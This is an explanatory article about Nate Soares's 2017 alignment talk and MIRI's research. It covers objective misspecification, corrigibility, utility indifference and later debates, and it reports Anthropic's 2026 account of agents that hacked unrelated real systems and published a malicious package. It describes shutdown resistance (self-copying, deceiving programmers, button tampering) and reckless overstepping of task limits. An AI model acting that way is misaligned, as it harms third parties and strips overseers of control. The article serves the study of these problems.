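# Nate Soares's 2017 Google talk "Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome"

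## The talk and MIRI's research priorities in 2017

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* is an introductory talk on AI alignment that Nate Soares gave at Google in the spring of 2017. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its operators intend. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to align systems more capable than people. In the talk, he discusses an enchanted broom ordered to fill a cauldron, a button for suspending the broom, and the evolution of the human brain, and he draws comparisons with rockets, space probes and computer security.

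Soares was a software engineer at Google before joining MIRI in April 2014. According to *Nate Soares*, a speaker profile from the think tank ITIF, he was the main author of most of MIRI's technical agenda. Luke Muehlhauser (2015) announced in *June 2015 Newsletter* that Soares would take over as executive director on June 1.

Soares modeled the talk on a lecture that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave at Stanford University in May 2016. *AI Alignment*, MIRI's abridged transcript of that lecture, already contains the cauldron, the suspend button and the engineering comparisons. Yudkowsky began by arguing that any agent whose choices do not undercut one another behaves as if it had a utility function, and he discussed programs that rewrite their own code at length. Soares leaves out both topics and spends more time on how people get a goal into a machine.

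MIRI posted a modified transcript of the talk on its blog by April 18, 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, republished it. The wording sometimes differs from what the Google audience heard, and part of the argument appears only in the eleven footnotes, some of which are several paragraphs long. In its May 2017 newsletter, MIRI recommended the talk as probably the best general introduction to its alignment work.

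### Advanced AI without rebellion

Soares used "advanced AI" to mean AI that can automate scientific and technological innovation. He thought people would probably build something like an automated scientist within his listeners' lifetimes, though he did not expect it within a year. He argued that science and technology had done more than anything else to change human and animal welfare, so automating them could change the world more than anything since the Industrial Revolution.

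He then sets aside two fears that he blames on anthropomorphism. One is that a capable machine will spontaneously develop human desires, such as a hunger for power, and the other is that it will examine its instructions, find them foolish and "rebel". Soares answers that an AI system is its source code, so even a program that rewrites its own objectives does so because the original code led it to. He also sees no reason to expect a machine that outdoes people at science to have a human-like mind. He compares it to airplanes, which carry more than birds and fly faster but don't heal or reproduce.

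This argument works against the idea of a ghost in the machine, but it is less helpful about systems that learn. Programmers write a neural network's training procedure, but the network's behavior depends on millions of numbers that the procedure sets and nobody chose. A machine can follow its code exactly and still do things that no programmer had in mind. Soares worries about this possibility for the rest of the talk.

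Soares treats consciousness as a separate matter from intelligence. A reader objected to this when he posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*. The reader wrote that if AI systems turn out to be conscious, a future in which they gradually replace people might not be a catastrophe. A reply on MIRI's behalf said that a general enough solution to alignment would also protect conscious machines, because people care about the suffering and happiness of minds in general. It added that a conscious machine is not guaranteed to do good. The reader was not satisfied and replied that trying to build one all-powerful aligned system carries large risks of its own. The exchange doesn't undermine the talk's technical argument, but it does bear on how bad a failure of alignment would be.

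### From the goal people intend to the goal a system pursues

Two definitions are necessary for everything that follows. An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome a score, which the system tries to make high. Since a system rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it works with the expected score: the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. For an action a and possible outcomes o,

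E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

An action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 10% chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected score of 0.9. Ideally, the system should take the action with the highest expected score, which mathematicians write as "argmax". It cannot check every action, so Soares writes "sorta-argmax" for a search that finds a high-scoring action in the time available.

His diagram of the whole process, which he calls dramatically simplified, starts with a group of humans and their intended goal, V, which may be a single task or everything they value. Human values are too complicated and context-dependent for anyone to write down, so a value learning process has to infer the goal from information about people. Soares compares this with machine vision, where researchers failed for decades to specify by hand what a cat looks like and then found it fairly easy to build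 systems that learn to recognize cats. The AI system ends up with a goal, U, and a search process looks for actions with a high expected score on U. If U and V differ, improving the search only makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Soares says journalists mostly ask about the beginning of this diagram (what if the wrong people build it?) or imagine that natural desires will pull U away from V. He thinks the question about the wrong people can wait until the right people could get a good result. To show that the right people could not, he imagines a box that takes any mathematical function and returns an input that makes its output extremely large. In the April 2017 text, he says he could use the box to cause a random catastrophe but does not know how to use it for good. The version now on MIRI's blog makes a narrower claim, that he does not know how to use the box to develop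 a new technology or advance a science without causing catastrophes. This is easier to defend because it is easy to think of a harmless use for such a box, and Soares himself mentions proving theorems.

Soares argues in a footnote that even if a smarter-than-human system understood a request to do what people mean, that understanding would not by itself make the system do it. Expecting otherwise, he says, confuses the system's model of the world with its objective function, U. The system may learn a great deal about human language and ethics and use that knowledge to raise its score on U, without U changing.

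In the footnote, Soares also explains why he thinks value learning is harder than ordinary learning. If a system's model of the world is wrong, and it mistakes a locked door for an open one, its plan fails and its score drops, so it has an incentive to correct the model. False beliefs also limit the damage, because they make the system less effective. If the model is accurate but U is wrong, the plans work and the score is high, so the system has no incentive to correct U. U may even have matched V throughout training and diverged only afterwards. Ordinary machine learning has well-tested measures of success, but Soares knew of none for value learning that would still work on much more capable systems.

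The asymmetry shows that understanding people does not by itself make a system serve them. It does not show how hard it would be to connect the two on purpose, by building U out of what the system has learned about human concepts. The footnote gives reasons to worry that this is hard but does not prove it.

Two priorities follow from the diagram: a sound value learning process, and assurance that the search serves the goal this process produces. Soares thinks the most neglected, tractable and important safety problems lie inside the search. Training can produce a system that scores well on a goal without having that goal as its own, which he illustrates with human evolution. He therefore wants developers to be able to "crack open the hood" and check which targets a system is working toward. He distinguishes this from most transparency research because he wants to understand the system's reasoning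 and how it relates to those targets.

Soares uses U both for the output of value learning and for whatever the finished system actually pursues, which obscures the difference between two possible failures. Value learning may get V wrong, or the search may optimize for something other than what was learned.

### Could an unlimited computer solve it?

In those years, MIRI chose problems using a test that Soares describes in another footnote. The test is whether you would know what program to run to solve a problem if you had a computer as large as you liked. If you would, you understand the problem and lack only speed; otherwise, you are confused about the problem itself.

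Chess passes this test because a program with unlimited computing power could build the tree of all possible games, work backward from the final positions, and report whether White has a winning move. Yudkowsky gives the history in his lecture. In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a famous chess-playing automaton, had to have a person inside, because a calculation follows a fixed path and a chess opponent does not. There was a person inside, but Poe was wrong that no machine could play chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon briefly described the unlimited-computer solution, then turned to ways of approximating it. In 1997, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

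Alignment fails the test even for goals that sound trivial. Soares says that even with an arbitrarily large computer, he could not build a smarter-than-human system that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. Nor could he build one that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible, a goal that involves no human ethics. He could, however, use AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, to write a program that powerfully optimized the future, though not in a direction he chose. He could also use a strong function optimizer to mine bitcoin or prove theorems. A short calculation is enough to check an answer in those two cases, but no one has a comparable way to check that the strawberry is on the plate and nothing terrible has happened.

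The exercise is meant to make ideas precise enough to refute. Yudkowsky remarks that proposals that assume unlimited computing fit on a whiteboard, where a colleague can show that they are wrong, while a vague plan to combine several learning algorithms makes no claim specific enough to criticize.

Passing the test is a modest achievement, since chess took another 47 years of work after that point. Engineers also may not need to pass it before they can build something that works. Vision researchers built programs that recognize cats without anyone writing down what a cat looks like, because they had labeled photographs and a way to count mistakes. Much of the disagreement over MIRI's approach is about whether human goals can be learned in the same way.

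### Two agendas and a forecast

MIRI had two research programs when Soares spoke. The older one, agent foundations, dates from 2014 and deals with the basic theory of reasoning and decision. In August 2016 MIRI announced that about half of its research effort would go to a new agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", led by Jessica Taylor. The new agenda was based on the assumption that highly capable systems would resemble the machine learning systems of the time. Soares refers his readers to this agenda for ways to stop the broom from trying too hard.

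MIRI published *2017 Updates and Strategy* on April 30, 2017, within weeks of the talk. Senior staff now thought it more likely that artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across most fields, would arrive before 2035, though they still gave medium-to-high probability to a later arrival. One reason was that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten top human players at Go without any large new idea. The update also included forecasts of progress that Soares had recorded on March 21, on a scale from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress"), and his scores for earlier years.

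| Research area | The problem | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | What makes one action better than another, especially when others can predict the agent's reasoning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | How to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and how to learn about a world that contains the learner | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
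| Vingean reflection | How a system can trust a successor too clever for it to predict | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | How to keep a flawed system open to correction | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | How to get the intended goal into the system | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The suspend button is a problem of error tolerance, and value learning belongs under value specification. Soares gave these two areas, the closest to the talk's examples, his lowest forecast for 2017. He had forecast a 3 for both in 2016, and the results fell short. His highest forecast for 2017 was for decision theory, which the talk barely covers.

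The scores cover only research that MIRI meant to publish, rate the largest single result expected in each area, and reflect the hours available as well as the difficulty. MIRI also noted that some current work did not fit the categories. Taylor and two colleagues were studying how Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every possible program, might give rise to subagents with aims of their own. This work is close to Soares's concern in the talk about what happens inside the search, but it has no row in the table. Even with these limits, the forecasts fit poorly with Soares's description of the neglected problems in the search as tractable.

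Outsiders disagreed about the value of the agent foundations work. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk there, wrote in July 2017 that he found other approaches more promising, such as having systems learn to reason from humans. Three months later Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives two reasons: a machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's 2016 paper "Logical Induction" very favorably, and Open Philanthropy had by then funded enough other groups that the money would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. The review is good evidence for the quality of the work on logical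 uncertainty, which Soares had given a score of 5 for 2016, but weak evidence about the strawberry problem.

### What became of the plans

On July 4, 2017, MIRI announced that it would put relatively little work into the machine learning agenda over the next year, as Timelines Wiki records. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked the change to the departures of Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch's leave, and the arrival of four new researchers. These staffing changes seem to explain the decision better than any result that counted against the agenda.

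Meanwhile MIRI had begun a third line of work. The April update described new and very preliminary research directions that MIRI would keep private until at least late 2017. Publishing them might slightly speed up the arrival of general AI, and secrecy would spare researchers from weighing that risk for each result. Work on agent foundations continued. By the end of the year, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI was looking for software engineers to try out some of its ideas in code. In November 2018 it made secrecy the default for most of its research. That autumn Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published "Embedded Agency", a long public account of problems in agent foundations.

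In a December 2020 post, according to Timelines Wiki's summary, MIRI's chief operating officer Malo Bourgon reported slow progress on the research directions begun in 2017 and a need to change course. His assessment concerns MIRI's private research, not the two published agendas to which Soares refers his audience in the talk. Because that research stayed private, outsiders cannot tell how much its failure to advance reveals about alignment in general.

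By 2024 MIRI had turned to policy and public communication, and Bourgon had become chief executive and Soares president. In a newsletter that year, Harlan Stewart, a new member of the communications team, wrote about international agreements to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Soares had ended his 2017 talk by urging everyone interested to try working on the open problems. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) quoted a footnote saying that Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter.

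## The broom that fills the cauldron

In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a segment of Disney's 1940 film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom carries in pail after pail of water, keeps going when the cauldron is full, and floods the workshop. Soares thinks this scene would illustrate articles about the dangers of AI much better than the pictures of the Terminator they tend to carry. In MIRI's transcript, he calls it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

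To explain why, he supposes that Mickey wrote a computer program and had the broom run it. The program has an objective function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if the cauldron is empty.

The program predicts the expected score of each action open to the broom, and a sorta-argmax search picks one that scores well. Soares admits that accurate prediction and clever search are nearly the whole problem of AI, but he assumes that the broom has them. Since the only possible scores are 1 and 0, the expected score equals the probability that the cauldron is full. The broom is following Mickey's program when it looks for ways to raise that probability.

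### Missing terms and endless pails

Soares finds two faults in the program. One is that Mickey cares about many things that he left out of the score. Soares writes down some of them, with numbers that are partly a joke:

| Outcome | Broom's score | Mickey's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cauldron full | 1 | 1 |
| Cauldron empty | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop flooded | not counted | −10 |
| It's funny | not counted | +0.2 |
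| Someone gets killed | not counted | −1,000,000 |

Mickey's real list would be far longer. Soares also quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who says that a system optimizing some variables will often push those left out of its score to extreme values. In Mickey's case, the omitted variable is the amount of water on the floor.

The other fault is that the program maximizes the expected score. Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. It isn't certain, because the cauldron may have a slow leak, or "full" may require water slightly above the brim. One more pail would halve the doubt from 0.1% to 0.05%, adding 0.0005 to the expected score. The broom fetches the pail because the score includes no penalty for doing so.

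Suppose the same pail also adds a 1% chance of flooding the workshop. By Mickey's scoring, that risk lowers the expected score by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is 200 times as much as the pail raises it. If the next pail halves the doubt again at the same risk, it raises the score by 0.00025 and the risk lowers it by 400 times as much, but the broom fetches that one too. A death matters so much more to Mickey than a flood that a one-in-two-billion chance of one would cancel the benefit of the first extra pail.

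Soares calls the goal Mickey had in mind task-like, meaning that limited effort is enough to finish it. An open-ended goal always rewards more effort. A score of one point per pail would obviously be open-ended. Mickey's score can also keep rewarding effort, although it looks safer because it can never exceed 1. At 99.9% confidence, all further pails together can add at most 0.001. But the probability of success can keep rising toward 1 without reaching it, and a maximizer with spare resources will use them for any gain, however small.

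The argument depends on effort carrying no penalty. If the broom lost 0.001 points for every pail, it would stop at 99.9%, because the next pail would gain it only 0.0005. But a penalty works only if it covers everything the broom might do. If Mickey penalizes pails but forgets to penalize, say, barricading the room so that nobody can empty the cauldron, the search will favor barricades.

Fixing one fault doesn't fix the other. With a penalty for flooding, the broom would refuse the pail in the example, but it would still put its spare effort into making a full cauldron and a dry floor slightly more certain, sacrificing whatever Mickey forgot to list. A broom that stopped once it was 99.9% sure the cauldron was full would no longer work to become more certain, but it could flood the room to reach 99.9%.

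Soares adds that a system with a modest overall goal can still contain an open-ended one. A subprocess that manages memory, for example, might resourcefully maximize some other score. Unless the designers understand the system well enough to notice this, a safe top-level goal may not help them.

### Three ways to ask for less

Mickey wanted the broom to fill the cauldron without trying too hard, without absurd strategies, and without large consequences he had not foreseen. In a footnote, Soares matches these wishes to three problems from the machine learning agenda that Jessica Taylor led at MIRI: mild optimization, conservatism and impact measures. Taylor et al. (2016) set out the agenda and treat all three as unsolved.

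Mild optimization means designing a system that stops when it has achieved its goal pretty well. The obvious method is satisficing, in which the system accepts any plan that clears a threshold. Taylor et al. explain why this can fail. A clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability may first consider making as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it clears the threshold.

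Taylor's own proposal is the quantilizer, which ranks possible actions by their chance of success and picks one at random from, say, the top 1% of some chosen distribution over actions. The random draw limits the harm, because a quantilizer set at 1% picks any given action at most 100 times as often as a draw from the whole distribution would. If ordinary draws cause little expected harm, the quantilizer causes at most 100 times that amount, even when the harm is of a kind nobody listed. A maximizer has no such limit, since it may choose a disastrous action every time. It is difficult to find a distribution that is safe to draw from and whose top 1% still accomplishes the task.

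Conservatism concerns the system's idea of the goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, describes the aim as training a classifier to form concepts that leave out highly atypical examples and edge cases. Taylor et al. imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must now make a screwdriver. If its concept is too simple, it may make an extremely tiny one, which is cheap to produce and still qualifies. It can make nothing if its concept is so strict that only the original 10,000 count. A conservative broom would aim for a cauldron that is full in the usual way, with no water heaped above the brim. Training a classifier and then searching for whatever it rates most highly does not achieve this, because the search tends to find strange objects that the classifier misjudges.

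An impact measure penalizes side effects. Taylor et al. discuss one that compares the predicted world if the system acts with the predicted world if it does nothing, and penalizes the difference. This would discourage the flood, but it would also penalize intended effects. A system that builds a house might score better by keeping the owner out, because the house would then change the owner's life less. Taylor et al. suggest exempting effects caused by achieving the goal, though some of those are unwanted too, such as the collapse of a badly designed house.

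The three problems need to be solved together. Taylor et al. point out that a system that maximizes as hard as it can under an impact penalty may devote every resource to keeping bystanders from noticing it. Such a system would still put no limit on its effort, like the broom that keeps fetching pails of water.

### "Do what I mean"

Many people's first thought is to give the machine a moral instruction in ordinary words. Soares associates this idea, perhaps unfairly, he says, with Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. He thinks the rule makes good stories for the same reason it makes a poor specification. A machine that followed it strictly would have to intervene constantly to prevent even tiny risks of slight harm. If people expect the machine to follow it loosely, they are relying on human judgment about when the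 rule applies, and nobody has said how to put that judgment into the machine. Soares would rather begin with tasks of limited scope, although he admits that people will want smarter-than-human AI for more ambitious things.

Soares argues that understanding what people mean does not by itself change a machine's objective, so it is not enough to respond, as many do, that an intelligent machine will understand us. His footnote on "Do What I Mean" gives three reasons why it is hard to give a machine the objective of doing what people mean. First, nobody knows how to state the idea precisely enough to program it. Second, a system might do what people mean only as a way to achieve something else, and a more capable version may find a better way. A broom that sought Mickey's praise, for example, would follow his wishes only until it found an easier way to get praised. Third, a system trained to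 value doing what people mean for its own sake may end up with a goal that matches this one only in training.

The complaint about programming is much weaker now than it was in 2017, because developers no longer need to define "what I mean" in code to get a system that usually does what they mean.

### Matthew Barnett's objection

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, showed how far this had gone. Later that year the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it had said, and he quoted Soares's talk as evidence of MIRI's earlier view.

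Barnett's argument depends on separating three achievements: a system understanding human values, people obtaining from it an explicit function that tells them how good any outcome is, and the system caring about acting on those values. His claim is about the second. He accepts that MIRI never expected understanding to be the obstacle, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares. He argues that MIRI had presented such a function as hard to build, yet it arrived as a by-product of training on text. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is good, and get an answer nearly as sensible as an ordinary person's. He cites the flooded workshop, Soares's remark that the serious question is whether "the objectives we've specified are correct", and the diagram that separates value learning from the search.

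Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict human judgments. He said the difficulty lies in getting those judgments into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes the required preferences so intricate. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the device if anyone could build it but give no reason to expect that someone will. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

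On the explicit function itself, Soares argued that the hard part of specifying values had always been picking out concepts that stay good when something very powerful optimizes for them, rather than knowing that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire. Human approval is a poor guide, since a strong optimizer can look for outcomes that people would approve of but shouldn't. Barnett responded that if ordinary people can pick out such concepts, GPT-4 nearly can as well. Soares denied that ordinary people can, at least directly and in a form fit to give to a superintelligence. Careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing the system at what humanity would conclude after long reflection. He also estimated that choosing something worth optimizing is less than a fifth of the whole problem.

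Rob Bensinger, their colleague at MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. But he did not think MIRI had ever considered Barnett's explicit function an important part of alignment. Barnett countered with a passage from Arbital, a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment. It says that a function from physical descriptions of the universe to true human value would probably solve "the whole problem". The passage supports him less than it seems to, because it describes a function that captures human value in full, while Barnett's would be only about as good as a person's judgment. Elsewhere in the discussion, Barnett agreed that flaws in a human-level specification could turn up under extreme optimization, and that people would still need ways to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

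In another exchange under Barnett's post, participants discussed what the function is good for. One said that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be built into the system and follow its reasoning at every step. The objection is fair, but it assumes that the system would act on the advice.

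Barnett's reading of the 2017 talk has real support. The broom's failure is one of specification, because by stipulation it pursues exactly the score that Mickey wrote, and that score is wrong. Soares confirmed this about a year later in an interview with the magazine Nautilus, saying that Mickey had successfully "aimed" his system and things still went badly. A broom that could consult GPT-4 about floods would have had a much better score to pursue. Soares also makes value learning one of his two priorities.

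The rest of the talk supports MIRI's side of the dispute. The "Do What I Mean" footnote draws Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and preferring six years before the dispute. Soares's wish to check a system's real targets also supports MIRI's side, as does his view that the most neglected problems lie in the search. In the Nautilus interview, he likewise ranked the problem of pointing a capable system in any chosen direction above that of choosing the direction. His comparison with machine vision also shows that he doesn't treat learned values as hopeless.

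The broom is therefore a poor illustration of the problem Soares considered most important. He came close to explaining why in the 2023 thread, where he said he usually began with the fragility of human values because it was the easiest step for most audiences. Barnett is right that people who learned MIRI's ideas through the cauldron story would have expected specification to be a central obstacle, and that ordinary specification has turned out easier than the story suggests. How reassuring this is depends on whether a human-level judge of outcomes is good enough, and Soares never said in the talk how good the judge must be. A better judge also wouldn't stop the endless pails, because a system that maximizes the judge's rating has the same incentive to go on forever.

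### Reckless agents in 2026

Barnett also said he did not expect near-future AIs to "fail dramatically" at filling a cauldron or at any task like it. He set no date, but by 2026 AI agents were working alone for many hours at a time, which is a harder test of his forecast than conversation with GPT-4.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026. The report covers four incidents, involving four models, during hacking exercises in which a model has to find a secret stored on a target machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. Models broke into the systems of unrelated companies. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed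 it.

Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of the task, and biased reasoning that explained away signs that the surrounding systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps.

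The models closely resembled the broom in some respects. None of the prompts said which systems were in bounds, so the instructions, like Mickey's score, left out something that the people who wrote them cared about. The models did not rebel or adopt goals of their own, and Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what they were doing. Ignorance of right and wrong was not the main problem either. In one experiment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case.

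But these models were stuck, which makes them closer to a broom that cannot find water and breaks into the neighbors' houses. One model's target had shut down partway through, and the model went looking for the secret elsewhere. Nobody had given the models a one-line score to maximize, and they were not trying to add a last fraction of a percent to a task already done.

Unlike the broom, the models also responded to words. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before the next step, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. With the reminder three steps back, it stopped only 40% of the time, and without one it never did. When told plainly that a target was on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic also reran the model whose target had shut down, this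 time with instructions that let it abandon the exercise without penalty, an offer that a pure maximizer of the task score would have ignored. The model quit in every rerun that started where it discovered the shutdown, but in only 40% of those that started later, while it was working out whether the internet was real.

Barnett's forecast holds up for everyday requests. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, found no other case as serious. But the forecast failed as a claim about every task like filling the cauldron, because capable models pursued a bounded task, with incomplete instructions, at the expense of people outside it. The incidents also bear on Barnett's argument with MIRI. Mythos 5 could usually recognize a real system when it saw the evidence in isolation, as Barnett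 would expect. But when Anthropic questioned it at points along the incident, it mostly denied that it might be doing real harm. When it admitted the possibility and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

Anthropic's account of the training also touches on mild optimization. The company had built exercises that could not be completed legitimately and rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic now considers omitting the exercises a mistake and no longer thinks they were particularly to blame for laziness. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such exercises showed much less biased reasoning. In a simulation of the incident, two newer models, Claude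 Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

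## The suspend button

A common response to the flooded workshop is that Mickey can always shut the broom down. In *Fantasia* he tries this by chopping it up with an axe, but the splinters grow into more brooms carrying pails. Soares thinks this part of the film is realistic too, for systems that are good enough at predicting what happens around them.

His reasoning needs only the broom's original score, 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Suppose the broom estimates a 90% chance of filling the cauldron if it keeps running and no chance if Mickey stops it early. Any action that keeps Mickey from stopping it raises the expected score, and a capable search will tend to find such an action. Soares gives the examples of a system copying itself to the internet or tricking its programmers into thinking it is safer than it is. A system doesn't need to fear death to behave this way. In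 an example Soares borrows from Stuart Russell, a robot sent to the supermarket for milk takes the safer of two routes because it can't bring the milk home if it is wrecked.

Soares argues that designers have to do extra work to build a capable system that doesn't look for ways around shutdown. He doesn't conclude that shutting down a capable system is impossible. He also thinks nobody should run a program that would resist shutdown, even if they are sure the resistance would fail. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) compare adding restraints to such a program with adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its operators try to correct it or turn it off. They study the button as a small model of correction in general, and don't expect anyone to attach it to a real machine.

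### A point for being suspended

Soares's first repair is to write the button into the score:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full and the button is off,
U = 1 if the broom is suspended and the button is on,
U = 0 otherwise.

A loophole in the definition of "suspended" would defeat this fix. For example, the broom might technically suspend itself after building a helper that keeps filling the cauldron. Soares therefore assumes the definition has no loopholes, but the fix still fails.

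If filling succeeds 90% of the time and suspension always works, the broom's expected score is 0.9 with the button off and 1 with it on, so it gains 0.1 by getting someone to press the button. If suspension works only 80% of the time, it gains 0.1 by keeping the button off. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent will give up some expected score to prevent a press when shutdown scores too low, or to bring one about when shutdown scores too high. The second case is no safer, because an agent that cannot reach its button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

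Soares wants a way of combining a normal goal with a suspend goal that meets three conditions:

- Operators can switch the system from one goal to the other.
- The system has no incentive to control which goal is active.
- If its normal work might accidentally damage the switch, the system has an incentive to prevent that.

### Utility indifference

The most developed attempt in 2017 was utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 paper. It adds a correction, θ, to the score for suspension, so that the system expects the same total whether the button is on or off:

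The utility function U equals U_normal if the button is off and U_suspend + θ if the button is on, where θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend].

With filling at 0.90 and suspension at 1, θ is −0.10. The broom's expected utility is 0.90 whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by influencing the button. But Soares reports that this formula cannot satisfy the condition about protecting the switch. He says it is equivalent to setting the system's probability of a press to zero, so the system will approve an update that deletes the button's code as dead code.

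Soares doesn't give a worked example, but suppose the button has a 0.2 chance of being pressed and an update deletes the button code. The update raises the chance of filling the cauldron to 0.91 and cuts the chance that a press suspends the system from 1 to 0.

| Choice | Score if button off | Score if button on | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the update | 0.90 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
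| Accept it, θ recomputed | 0.91 | 0 + 0.91 = 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Accept it, θ fixed at −0.10 | 0.91 | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 | 0.708 |

With θ recomputed, the broom accepts the update no matter how likely the button is to be pressed. The update makes suspension impossible, but θ rises enough to offset the whole loss.

The failure depends on that recomputation, which the notation in MIRI's transcript hides by showing θ as a single number. Soares and colleagues make the dependence explicit. Their correction is a function of the action a:

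f(a) = E[U_normal | button off, a] − E[U_suspend | button on, a].

With a fixed θ, the broom would refuse this update, but it would stop being indifferent as soon as some other action changed its expected score for only one button position. If the broom found a bigger pail that raised its chance of filling the cauldron to 0.99, it would expect 0.99 with the button off and still only 0.90 with it on, so it would again have a reason to prevent a press. The 2015 paper gives the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery.

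Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with the recomputed correction will give up any amount of its ability to shut down for any gain on its normal goal, however small. In their example, an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site would make no extra effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button.

The paper also describes a failure that the talk leaves out. Soares told his audience that the system "won't deliberately tamper with the button", but under the paper's formula it sometimes will. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The formula counts only the outcomes in which the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, those are the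 ones where the coin lands heads, so building the arm scores 10. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, even though the arm doesn't change how the coin lands.

The paper suggests that treating hypothetical events differently might fix the coin problem. The agent's loss of its ability to shut down looks harder to fix, because the method is built on compensating the agent for shutdown. Armstrong's own version avoids this loss but makes the agent take bad gambles, as though it held false beliefs. It is also unclear how much effort an agent should spend on protecting its switch. An agent told to protect it above all else might never stop checking that it could still shut down, much as the broom keeps fetching pails.

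### Theory after the talk

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a version of indifference that sets the reward for shutdown only once the system has reached the point where someone can press the button. Carey shows that the system may still do better by avoiding that point, or by turning itself into a system with no button. He suggests making the reward equal to what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

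Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give conditions under which indifference does work. The human must be vigilant, ordering a shutdown whenever that is better than letting the system act, and must remain able to shut down the system and any helpers it builds. The system must also treat every instruction as possible, and caution must have no downside. Carey and Everitt thus assume much of what the 2015 paper could not secure. They acknowledge that an indifferent agent does not prepare for a shutdown order and may build helpers that ignore one.

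The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed giving up the balancing of scores. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the theorem behind his proposal. An agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Thornley makes six assumptions. Most are standard rules of rational choice, and one is that the agent cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of the effects. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause one.

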